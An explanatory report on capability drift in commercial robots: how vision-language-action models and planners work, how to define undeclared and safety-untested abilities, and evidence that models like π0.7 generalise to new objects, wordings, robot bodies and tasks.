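# Capability drift in general-purpose commercial robots

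## Commercial robots and the models that control them

A commercial robot is a machine that a company sells or rents out to do physical work, such as delivering meals, lifting crates in a warehouse or folding laundry in a home. For decades, engineers wrote control software for one job at a time. Makers now increasingly use robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn from many tasks and often from many different robots. One such model can control a robot across all of those tasks, and the robot may also be able to do things its maker doesn't advertise. Capability drift occurs when a robot becomes able to perform tasks beyond those its maker declared and tested.

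### What companies sell the robots to do

Delivery robots, small wheeled boxes that carry takeaway food from restaurants to customers, are already common on the pavements of several American cities. Serve Robotics (2026), which Uber spun off in 2021, reports that it has deployed more than 2,000 robots across the United States, and that an average of 792 made deliveries in the second quarter of 2026, against 160 a year earlier. The figure of 792 includes indoor service robots for hospitals, a business that Serve entered in 2026 by buying their maker, Diligent Robotics. In December Serve extended its service to South Side neighbourhoods of Chicago with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Serve's robots now also carry laundry, but this is not evidence of more capable software, because the same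 box can hold food or clothes. The street robots remain limited. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a robot that can do most tasks alone but cannot stand up again after a fall, in a year when Americans kicked and tipped over many delivery robots.

The best-documented warehouse humanoid is Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics. At a site run by the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic crates, called totes, off small mobile robots and sets them on a conveyor. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that Digit also stacks totes on the floor there. Agility names the industrial supplier Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm as further commercial customers, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit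 humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility's robots have so far worked inside guarded cells that keep employees out of reach.

These fleets are tiny. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility's stock-market filing shows three robots at its main customer and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. The large numbers in this business are mostly plans. GXO and Apptronik intend to bring up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

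Published figures for home robots cover orders and factory capacity more than robots at work. 1X sells NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025) mentions unloading the dishwasher, watering plants and folding laundry, but warns that the robot still needs help. According to 1X's *NEO Factory*, customers reserved 10,000 robots within five days of the launch in October 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) reported that the company then opened a Californian plant with capacity for that many in its first year. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of 2026 as the target for first deliveries to private customers. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's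 *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but working under an operator who wears a virtual-reality headset. NEO therefore has customers waiting but is not yet proven in homes.

Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoid robots went into use worldwide in 2025, but that the number doing work is in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

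### Programmed routines and learned policies

Newer software replaces the step-by-step programming used in older industrial arms. To make such an arm move metal blanks from a tray to a press, an engineer stores the position of the tray, the angle of approach, the width of the grip and the order of the movements, and the arm repeats the sequence thousands of times. If someone pushes the tray ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses the blank unless the engineer foresaw the case and added a camera and a rule for it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, by Google DeepMind's head of robotics (Parada, 2026), describes most of today's robots as either pre-programmed for narrow, repetitive sequences or teleoperated, which means that a person steers them remotely.

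A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into movement. In newer robots it is usually a trained neural network. A policy for moving totes, for example, uses camera images of the tote and readings from the robot's joints to produce the movements that grasp the tote and keep the robot upright under the load. The network learned during training which movements go with which images, so nobody has to enter the tote's coordinates, and the robot can often handle a tote that sits askew or in shadow.

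Commercial robots mix the two approaches. Agility Robotics builds Digit's skills from conventional control methods, teleoperated demonstrations and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and feedback. Much of the reinforcement learning happens in simulation, where the company runs tens of thousands of scenarios in parallel.

A robot's control network can perform many kinds of task if it is trained on broad data and takes the instruction as one of its inputs. The same network can then fold a shirt or open a microwave, depending on the instruction. A network trained only to move totes will do little else. An engineer can list the tasks of a programmed robot by reading its code, but no such list exists for a broadly trained network, so the maker has to test the robot to find out what it can do.

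### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs motor commands. One example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence. The paper *π0.7*, by its builders Ai, Amin and colleagues, gives enough detail to follow a full cycle.

The network receives images from up to four cameras, with one facing forward, one on each wrist and, on mobile robots, one facing back. It can also receive up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced a second apart, which give it a short memory. Sensors report the position of every joint. The text input contains the task (for example, "peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler") and a few settings, such as the desired speed.

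All of this enters the backbone, which is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The backbone of π0.7 has about 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Physical Intelligence started its training from Gemma 3, a model that Google had already trained. The backbone supplies knowledge of objects and words, such as which object on a crowded counter is the "peeler". Its output at this stage is a set of internal number patterns, which a smaller network takes as input.

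That smaller network, the action module or "action expert", has 860 million parameters, which brings the whole model to about 5 billion. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 commands, each setting target positions for the joints or for the gripper. This technique, called flow matching, suits robots because there are usually several good ways to reach for an object. A network that predicted the average of these could send the gripper between two good paths and miss the object.

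Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands a second, so one run of the network covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new run based on fresh pictures, so it gets a new plan two or three times a second. If the vegetable rolls away, the next run can take account of it. A simple controller converts each target position into motor effort. The network computes the next run while the arm is still moving, and its training included artificial delays of up to 240 milliseconds to keep the joins between runs smooth.

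The training goal has a compact form. Write *a* for a run of actions in the training data, *o* for the recent camera images and joint readings, and *C* for the prompt, meaning the instruction and everything that accompanies it. Training adjusts the parameters so that the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)

over the data set becomes as large as possible. Here π(*a* | *o*, *C*) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded actions, given what the robot sensed and was told. (Flow matching raises an approximate lower bound on this quantity, which in practice serves the same end.)

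Neither the formula nor the cycle contains a list of tasks. The instruction is one more input, and the network will turn any sentence into 50 commands, even one that nobody used in training, though the resulting movements may achieve nothing. Any limit on which instructions the robot accepts has to come from the model's training examples or from software that the maker puts around the model.

### What the models learn from

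Teleoperated demonstrations are the core of the training data. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records images, joint positions and commands. Physical Intelligence collected such recordings with many kinds of robot, in laboratories, in rooms furnished like homes and in real homes. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes training on recordings of thousands of tasks from three types of robot. Demonstrations are slow to gather because each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time.

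Autonomous runs, which are recordings of robots controlled by earlier models, need less labour but include fumbles and outright failures. A network that copied all of them alike would learn the fumbles too. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its duration, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given stretch. When π0.7 controls a robot, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of what the recordings contain. The labels make bad examples useful because the network learns what separates them from good ones. In the team's comparisons, removing either the labels or the autonomous runs made the model perform worse.

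Video of people, often filmed with worn cameras that show the wearer's hands, adds a wider range of activities. It contains no motor commands, so π0.7 learns from part of it indirectly. A separate image generator trained on such video produces a picture of how the scene should look in the near future, for example with the fridge door open. The VLA then works out movements that lead towards that picture.

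Web data consists of images, captions, text, and questions and answers about pictures. It has little to do with movement, but it gives the model much of its vocabulary and knowledge of objects. For NEO, 1X used a related mixture, fine-tuning a video model trained on internet-scale footage with robot data (1X, 2026).

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Before π0.7, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned separate specialist models for jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes. The company now reports that one general model performs about as well as those specialists.

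An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, sensors and grippers or hands. Physical Intelligence's lightweight two-armed robot and a pair of UR5e industrial arms are different embodiments. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, so folding the same shirt takes different movements. Zero-shot means done without any training examples of that task, or of that task on that robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a zero-shot example in which a two-armed research robot called ALOHA performed tasks for which the team had recorded examples only on a pair of Franka arms.

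### History

The term "vision-language-action model" goes back to RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. RT-2 was a vision-language model, already trained on web data, that was further trained to write out robot movements the same way it wrote words. Later that year, a group of laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and showed that training on data from other kinds of robot could improve a model. Zero-shot transfer of skills between different kinds of robot remained rare, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025). The model described in that paper, released to selected partners in September 2025, controlled ALOHA, the Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid without separate training for each. It came with a second model to plan the work. Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026 and extended control from a humanoid's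 upper body to its legs.

### Planners

A VLA on its own suits fairly short instructions. For example, Parada describes the Apollo 2 humanoid, controlled by Gemini Robotics 2, responding to a request to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walks to the table, picks up the can and places it in the bin. Longer jobs call for a planner, a language or vision-language model that splits a goal into steps and passes them to a policy. In Google DeepMind's July 2026 system, the planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning").

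Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain how a developer connects a planner to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The developer registers the VLA as a tool the planner can call, like a web search or a calculator, and streams live video, sound or text into the planner. The planner chooses a step and sends the VLA an instruction for it. It then uses the video to judge the step's progress, and moves on or has the robot try again.

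In an example from the 2025 version of the system, a user asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and chooses suitable clothes. It then sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks this into steps of a few seconds each, beginning with picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and can break those into motions as small as closing the gripper. The VLA doesn't need any information about London's weather. A better planner can therefore widen the range of goals a robot like this can attempt, even if the network that moves its arms stays the same.

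The layers communicate in ordinary sentences, so the parts are interchangeable. ER 2 can direct any VLA that accepts instructions in words. In one demonstration, it had Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fetch a snack using the robot's existing navigation and arm commands. Hansen and Xu also tested the planner with a human operating the robot by remote control in place of the VLA. Physical Intelligence divides the work similarly, but its planning layer is a second network with the same architecture as π0.7. A person can also take over the planning role and instruct the robot one step at a time.

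Long jobs fail more often than short ones because each added step is another chance to fail. If each of five steps succeeds 92 per cent of the time, the reported rate for Gemini Robotics 2 at unscrewing a light bulb, a robot that never retries will complete the whole job about 66 per cent of the time. The model's success rate is lower for tying a trash bag (44 per cent) and sealing a ziplock bag (40 per cent), according to press figures collected in The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Retrying helps only if the planner can detect that a step has failed, which is still difficult. When Hansen and Xu had ER 2 sort video frames into five levels of progress, from barely begun to nearly complete, it chose the right level 57.4 per cent of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy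 and an average error of just under a second.

Any developer can use the planner through Google's public API, but only early-access partners can use the VLA. Apptronik is among the companies working with Google DeepMind. Its Apollo robots are now part of GXO's plan for warehouse work and also appear in demonstrations of a model meant to tidy a cluttered room.

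## What capability drift means

In this report, capability drift means that a robot becomes able to do more, so that its maker's description and safety tests no longer cover everything it can do. The phrase is not an established technical term, and researchers who write about drift in AI systems usually mean that something has got worse. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the word for the way language-model agents' behaviour gets worse over long interactions. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), on programs that modify themselves, describes "loss-only drift" in an agent that plays the board game Gomoku, where later versions failed some test positions that an earlier one had passed and passed none that it had failed.

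### Three sets of tasks

Three sets make the definition exact:

- *C* is the set of tasks the robot can complete at or above a chosen success rate.
- *D* is the set of tasks the maker declares, for example in the manual or the sales contract.
- *V* is the set of tasks the maker has tested for safety.

The undeclared abilities are the tasks in *C* but not in *D*, written *C* \ *D* ("*C* minus *D*"). Capability drift is the growth of this set over time. Between an earlier date 0 and a later date 1, the drift consists of the tasks in

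(*C*₁ \ *D*₁) \ *C*₀.

These are the tasks that the robot can do now but could not do before, and that its maker still does not declare. Subtracting all of *C*₀ excludes old abilities that the maker has only deleted from its brochure.

Robots can lose some abilities while gaining others, so comparing lists of abilities is better than comparing totals. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, one version of the Gomoku agent gained 522 test positions and lost 139, a loss hidden by the net gain of 383. Totals mean even less for household tasks, because "fold laundry" can count as one task or as twenty.

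*D* and *V* can differ. A maker may advertise a task without testing its safety, or test a task it does not advertise, such as lifting an overweight load, because it expects customers to try it. *C* \ *V*, the abilities without a safety test, is therefore worth tracking separately. Learning more about *C* does little to enlarge *V*. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), benchmarks for general robot policies measure how well the policies cope with unfamiliar conditions, not how safe they are.

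### How the success rate and the tools change the answer

Ai and colleagues report that the π0.7 model's success rate often exceeds 90 per cent on tasks from the training data and is 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. These new tasks belong to *C* if the threshold is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent.

A small improvement in single steps can also bring a long task into *C* quite suddenly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works this out for language models. It counts a problem as "feasible" if the model solves it at least 12.5 per cent of the time, or one try in eight. A model that gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). At 70 per cent per step, it solves the problem about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), so the problem becomes feasible even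 though nobody trained the model on the whole problem.

The right threshold depends on the purpose. A customer who wants clean dishes needs a robot that nearly always succeeds. For a dangerous task, a much lower threshold makes sense, because someone who wants the result can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64 per cent.

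Measurements can be unstable even with a fixed threshold. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, trained simulated robots several times with the same method, changing only the random seed. Peak success ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent. A tester with a 50 per cent threshold could therefore have put the task inside or outside *C*, depending on the run.

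The meaning of capability drift also depends on what counts as success. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, found that policies often completed the early parts of a long task but failed at the final, precise ones. A half-finished task can matter as much for safety as a finished one, because a robot that picks up a knife and then fails to cut the bread is still holding the knife.

*C* also depends on tools, including grippers, software and human hints. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled several robot bodies through software interfaces that ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps a policy aim by nudging the robot's gripper towards a target, which a person can set by clicking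 on the camera image. With this help, a real Franka arm's average score for moving objects and stacking cups rose from 32 to 79 per cent, counting partial successes as half, with no change to the policy's parameters.

Adding a tool can also remove tasks from *C*. In simulated tests where only the appearance of the objects had changed, the same kind of steering lowered average success from 86.5 to 73.2 per cent, because the unaided policy was already doing well. A complete statement about *C* must therefore include the success rate, the definition of success and the tools used.

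### Unnoticed abilities, added abilities and new uses

When a robot does something its maker never declared, there are three possible explanations.

An unnoticed ability is one that a robot had when it was sold but that nobody had looked for. Ordinary testing can miss such abilities entirely. In one scene from the steering experiments, an instruction asked for a particular pack of butter. The policy picked up something else on all 32 tries without steering, but picked up the right butter on 26 of 32 with it. Steering controls only the gripper's position, so the original policy still has to grasp and release the object, which suggests that the ability was already present. Gökmen and colleagues also show mathematically that steering multiplies the probability of each movement by a finite factor, so it cannot produce a movement that had zero probability. This is weaker evidence, because a policy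 that starts from random noise gives some tiny probability to almost any movement.

Makers cannot identify such abilities just by examining the training data. Ai and colleagues write that they could not be certain which tasks π0.7 had "seen", because related skills may appear in the data under other labels or as part of other tasks.

Robots gain added abilities after they are sold, for example through retraining, a new planner or a new gripper. Qin and colleagues point out that a retrained skill comes without a list of changes, and that a fault in it may show up only once the robot is back at work. They distinguish retraining from changes to a system's prompt or tools, which leave the network's parameters alone. The distinction matters less for *C*, since either kind of change can make new tasks possible. The change can also come from another company. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features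 in regulated software* (2026) notes that a new version of a provider's model can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's own code.

A robot has a new use when one of its abilities stays the same but people want that ability for a new purpose.

Strictly, only added abilities are drift. Unnoticed abilities are in *C* \ *D* from the first day, so discovering them adds to what people know about *C* without changing *C*. The two kinds look alike to an outsider, and neither has been tested for safety. A maker can tell them apart by keeping a copy of the robot's original software and trying the task on it with the original tools.

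Whether an ability was unnoticed or added depends on which tools count as available at sale. The butter task was an unnoticed ability if buyers could already get the click-to-aim software, and an added one if somebody wrote it a year later. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly divides language models' abilities into "latent" ones, which prompting or steering can bring out, and "absent" ones, which need further training. By that standard, the butter task was latent at sale even if the software came later.

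### Dual use

Something is dual use if people can use it for both a beneficial purpose and a harmful or military one. According to Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Arms-control and export-control specialists commonly use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin prefer a broader sense, which covers any potentially harmful use the developers did not intend. They add that military use is not necessarily misuse.

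"Dual use" describes the purposes a thing could serve, not a change in the thing. A kitchen knife is dual use when a shop sells it and is still dual use in a drawer. A robot can likewise be dual use without drifting, and one that learns to water plants has drifted without becoming noticeably more dangerous. Drift and dual use are still connected, though. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open models are becoming more "misuse-ready" as they come to work across many robot bodies, because a person with a harmful purpose then has less engineering left to do.

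### Neighbouring terms

*What is model drift?* (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024) defines *model drift* as a decline in a model's performance caused by changes in the data or in the relationship between inputs and outputs. If a warehouse replaces its grey totes with transparent ones and the robot starts to miss them, *C* shrinks. The remedy is to retrain the model, which may also add abilities that nobody planned.

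Safety engineers also speak of *practical drift*, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to get more work done. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an airport that shortens the time aircraft spend on the runway in good weather. As long as nothing goes wrong, nobody notices that the risk has risen. With a robot, this drift would leave *C* unchanged, but the tests behind *V* would no longer match how people operate it.

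A robot has a *malfunction* when it fails to work as designed, perhaps because a sensor has broken, and repairing the robot ends the malfunction. A robot may have drifted even though it is in perfect working order.

*Hacking* changes who controls a robot. An intruder who takes over a delivery robot can put its existing abilities to a new use, and may also give it new abilities by installing a different policy. Righetti and Boulanin treat such attacks as a problem of poor security rather than dual use.

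The term *function creep* comes from the study of databases and surveillance. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines it as a change in the proper purpose of a data-processing system that transforms the system without people noticing and is therefore open to dispute. People give the system a different job, though its abilities may stay the same. An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that people wrongly treat function creep as an exception, since the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. That objection applies even more to a robot whose control model accepts any instruction in words.

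### Three hard examples

Using a delivery drone to carry something harmful is a new use, not capability drift, because the drone still picks up a load of ordinary weight and flies it to an address. This assumes that the task lists describe physical actions rather than intentions. Otherwise, "deliver a parcel" and "deliver a weapon" would be separate tasks, and every new bad intention would count as a new ability. Modifying the drone to double its range, however, would give it a new ability.

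A robot vacuum cleaner maps a home to clean it. If the company later passes the map to someone who wants to watch the residents, that is function creep. The vacuum cleaner is still only mapping and cleaning, so *C* has not changed. If an update lets it recognise faces or patrol the rooms while the owner is out, those new abilities count as drift unless the maker declares them.

The owner of a robot sold to fold laundry might find that it can also cut a loose thread with scissors. This is plausible, since *The Case for Physical AI Safety* mentions robot arms with dexterous hands that already use scissors. The discovery does not show when the robot gained the ability. If the robot can also cut the thread with its original software, the ability was there from the start but unnoticed. If it can do so only with the current version, an update added the ability. In either case, the maker tested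 the robot with soft cloth and not with blades, so the task lies outside *V*.

### A warehouse robot with a better planner

The robot, task lists and percentages in this example are invented. A maker sells a warehouse robot and later connects it to a better planner, without changing the policy that moves its arms and legs.

| Task (invented) | In *D*? | In *V*? | Success at sale | Success with new planner |
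|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a tote to the conveyor | Yes | Yes | 98% | 98% |
| Stack totes on the floor | Yes | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| Lift an overweight tote | No | Yes | 85% | 85% |
| Pick up a loose carton | No | No | 95% | 95% |
| Push open a fire door | No | No | 95% | 95% |
| Fetch a carton from the next room | No | No | 5% | 81% |
| Clear eight cartons from an aisle | No | No | 2% | 66% |

With a threshold of 80 per cent, *C* at sale contains the first five tasks. Three of them are undeclared: lifting the overweight tote, picking up the carton and opening the fire door. The maker has tested the overweight lift, so *C* \ *V* contains only the carton and door tasks.

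The new planner turns "fetch a carton from the next room" into four instructions that the policy can already follow. Each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so the whole task succeeds about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴) and enters *C*. Clearing the aisle takes eight such steps, so it succeeds about 66 per cent of the time and stays outside *C*. The drift is therefore one task. It would be two tasks with a threshold of 60 per cent and zero with a threshold of 90 per cent.

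If the planner noticed every failed step and tried it once more, each step would succeed 99.75 per cent of the time, and even the aisle task would reach 98 per cent. This assumes a second try is as likely to work as the first, which is often false because a robot that has misjudged the shape of a carton will probably misjudge it again. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), robots with planners looked for tasks more actively than robots running a policy alone and often chose suitable instructions, but errors in movement left them repeating the same step. A better planner can still enlarge *C*. Ai and colleagues trained a planning layer on spoken, step-by-step coaching, and π0.7 then completed new kitchen tasks by itself without new recordings of movements.

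Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot adds carton-fetching to its brochure. The task joins *D* and is no longer an undeclared ability, but it remains in *C* \ *V* until somebody tests it. The fire door also needs attention, because at sale the robot opened it only if someone asked it to. With the new planner, the robot can go through the door when a worker asks only for a carton from the next room.

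## Performing tasks that were not in the training data

Robot foundation models can do some things that nobody demonstrated to them. How much this matters depends on what is new. Suppose a robot has learned to load mugs into a dishwasher. Its owner might move it to an unfamiliar kitchen with oddly shaped mugs, or ask it to load "the things I drink coffee from". A company might run the same policy on a bigger robot with longer arms. Someone might ask the robot to load an air fryer, though nobody has guided it through that task.

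Researchers call success in any of these cases generalisation, and often zero-shot performance. The evidence is strongest for new objects and rooms and weakest for new tasks. New tasks are the most relevant to capability drift, because a robot that handles an unfamiliar mug is still doing the job its maker declared.

### New objects and rooms

VLAs perform fairly well when only the surroundings change. In *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) are sceptical that VLAs can do new tasks, but accept that varied training data lets them do known tasks with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot carried out most of the instructions to tidy things away, open and close furniture and clean up spills.

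High scores on popular simulated tests mostly reflect this milder kind of generalisation. One common protocol trains and tests policies on the same 18 types of task, with 249 variations. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) points out that this protocol mainly measures how a policy handles variations of tasks it has practised.

Some of these tests have also become too easy to separate good models from better ones. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, reports that leading models now exceed 98 per cent on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Strong recent models reach only about 40 to 55 per cent on RoboCasa, which has richer scenes and harder manipulation. A model can therefore look almost perfect or quite unreliable depending on which test its builders report.

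The label "zero-shot" can mislead for the same reason. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) uses it for a model that gets no extra training for the test tasks and whose earlier training data excludes the test scenes, lighting and particular objects. That is a sound test of how the model handles new surroundings, but it doesn't establish that the type of task was new.

### New wording

Ai and colleagues set up 14 scenarios in the unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. Each scenario had a sequence of three to six instructions. The rooms were cluttered, so the robot could have done many things other than what it was told. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6, two earlier models from the same company.

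A second test, on an office desk, compared ordinary and unusual phrasing. All three models did well with instructions like "put the spoon to the left of the fork". π0.7 was clearly better when the instruction required some interpretation, such as one that described a spoon only by its use for eating soup, or asked for the fruit on the largest plate. π0.7 improved further when the separate image generator supplied a picture of the desired result, because the generator was trained on web images and could interpret unusual phrases.

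The most revealing tests required the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In the training recordings, people clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. A model can learn to reproduce this by looking at the objects and ignoring the instruction. The team instead told the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. In another test, the robot had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the team had only collected recordings of the opposite trip. The earlier models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did much better, though it needed the generated pictures to succeed at the fridge task.

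The older models' habits were a nuisance, but they also worked as an accidental safeguard. A robot that always puts dishes in the tub will do so even if someone tells it to throw them away. Better instruction-following removes this safeguard, because the robot also becomes more likely to obey bad instructions. In the table-clearing test, for example, π0.7 earned its points by putting crockery in the rubbish as instructed.

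Wording can also decide whether a tester finds an ability. Lucy Shi, one of π0.7's builders, described an early air-fryer experiment in which the robot succeeded 5 per cent of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana as *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. This is an interview anecdote, not a controlled result, but a safety tester who had tried only the first wording would have concluded that the robot could not use an air fryer.

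### New robot bodies

Cross-embodiment transfer means using a skill learned on one robot body on a different body. It is difficult because the same commands produce different movements on arms of different lengths, and the cameras record the scene from different positions. It is also harder to collect data from many types of robot than from many homes. A company can record in hundreds of homes, but even Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled data set, covers only a few dozen types of robot.

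Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, found that without further training, VLAs rarely worked on a robot that differed even slightly from those in their data, such as one with another gripper or a wrist camera in a new position. They traced much of the problem to the way models learn movements. The vision-language backbone usually learns to output numbers or arbitrary codes, which are unrelated to the language it already knows. Zha and colleagues instead trained it to describe each movement in plain words, such as "move forward 3cm, tilt forward 30 degrees", while a smaller action module still produced the motor commands.

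The resulting model, LAP-3B, succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time on average on robots absent from its training data, about twice the rate of the best earlier VLAs. Its design closely follows π0.5 except for the descriptions in words, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the descriptions caused the improvement. The success rate is still far too low for most paid work.

Ai and colleagues studied an easier situation, in which the model had trained on the robot but had no recordings of that robot doing the task. In stages, they increased the difference between the robots in the recordings and the robot in the test. All three of their models, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7, set a table easily, because the recordings of that task came from several kinds of robot. Putting a pouch in a backpack was harder, since all the recordings came from the large UR5e arms and the test used the company's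 smaller two-armed robot. π0.5 did very poorly on this task, while π0.6 and π0.7 coped. For putting shirts into a grocery bag, the recordings came from the small two-armed robot and the test used a single UR5e arm. π0.7 did much better there than both earlier models.

Folding laundry requires much more precision. The team had recorded most of its folding on the small two-armed robot and none on the pair of UR5e arms, yet π0.7 folded towels and shirts with the UR5e arms. Human operators of the small robot usually approach the cloth with a tilted gripper and press it against the table before lifting. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of those arms better.

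To judge how hard this was, the team recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who had spent an average of about 375 hours steering robots. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair before. Each made three attempts by remote control, with no practice first. Each attempt could earn up to three points for completing the folds in order and up to three for neatness, and only six points counted as success.

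| | Average progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, with generated pictures | 85.6% | 80% |
| Ten expert operators, first attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The gap in full success is meaningless because a single human attempt accounts for more than three percentage points. The result is impressive, but it compares the robot with people who were new to the job and using a machine that is awkward to steer. They would probably have improved with a few hours' practice.

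For a maker of industrial arms, the finding means that a heavy arm may be able to do a task that was taught on a cheap, light robot running the same model, and do it with much more force. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a trial programme run its latest models on their own robots. Some of them will presumably try combinations of robot and task that the company has never tested.

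### New tasks

A new task is harder for a model than a new scene. *Zero-WAM* (2026) explains that the policy must use only the instruction and what it can see to work out how objects will respond to movements it has not practised for that purpose. The paper also concludes that training VLAs on more data has not closed this gap.

π0.7 provides the best evidence that the gap is narrowing. Ai and colleagues first tried short tasks for which they had collected no robot data. Given only an instruction, π0.7 could press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a rice cooker, wipe headphones with a cloth and spin a desk fan.

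One instruction was not enough for longer unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, which has several stages and can take the robot up to five minutes. A person therefore coached the robot with instructions such as "open the air fryer with the left hand" and "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand". With this help, π0.7 could load and empty the air fryer and toast a bagel, which included turning the toaster oven's knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cupboard. π0.5 and π0.6 achieved very little with the same coaching because they could not follow the instructions.

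The team trained a planning layer on such coaching sessions, and across five tasks it did roughly as well as a live coach. The coach had told the robot the order of the steps, and the policy could already produce the movements.

Compositional generalisation means performing a new task by combining learned skills in a new way. In their announcement, Ai and colleagues describe π0.7's results as the "first signs" of this ability. However, π0.7 still succeeds at new tasks only 60 to 80 per cent of the time, while its success rate on familiar tasks is often above 90 per cent.

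### Whether a task was really unseen

These percentages depend on sorting tasks into seen and unseen, which Ai and colleagues admit they cannot do with certainty. "Unseen" usually means that the team did not deliberately record the task, though related movements may be in the data. For example, the team's own robot recordings contained no air-fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in its videos of people and in data from other laboratories.

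The researchers kept recordings of earlier models attempting these test tasks out of the training data, so π0.7 could not have practised on the test itself. In the reversed tasks, a model that merely repeated its training examples would do the opposite of what the instruction asked. Success on those tasks therefore shows that the robot was following the instruction, although each grasp and release may have been familiar from training.

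Simulation allows tighter control. Zhou and colleagues built AGNOSTOS, a benchmark with 18 training tasks and 23 different test tasks. Each model that needed to adapt to the simulator trained on 200 demonstrations of each of the 18 training tasks, then attempted every test task 75 times without any demonstrations of it. Thirteen of the test tasks share an object or a type of movement with the training tasks, and the other ten share neither.

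None of the models did well. The best existing VLA, π0, a 2024 ancestor of π0.7, averaged 17.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues reached 30.1 per cent with their own method, which converts the most relevant training demonstrations into text and uses a language model to write out the gripper positions for the new task. But their method had an advantage, because the simulator gave it the exact locations of the objects.

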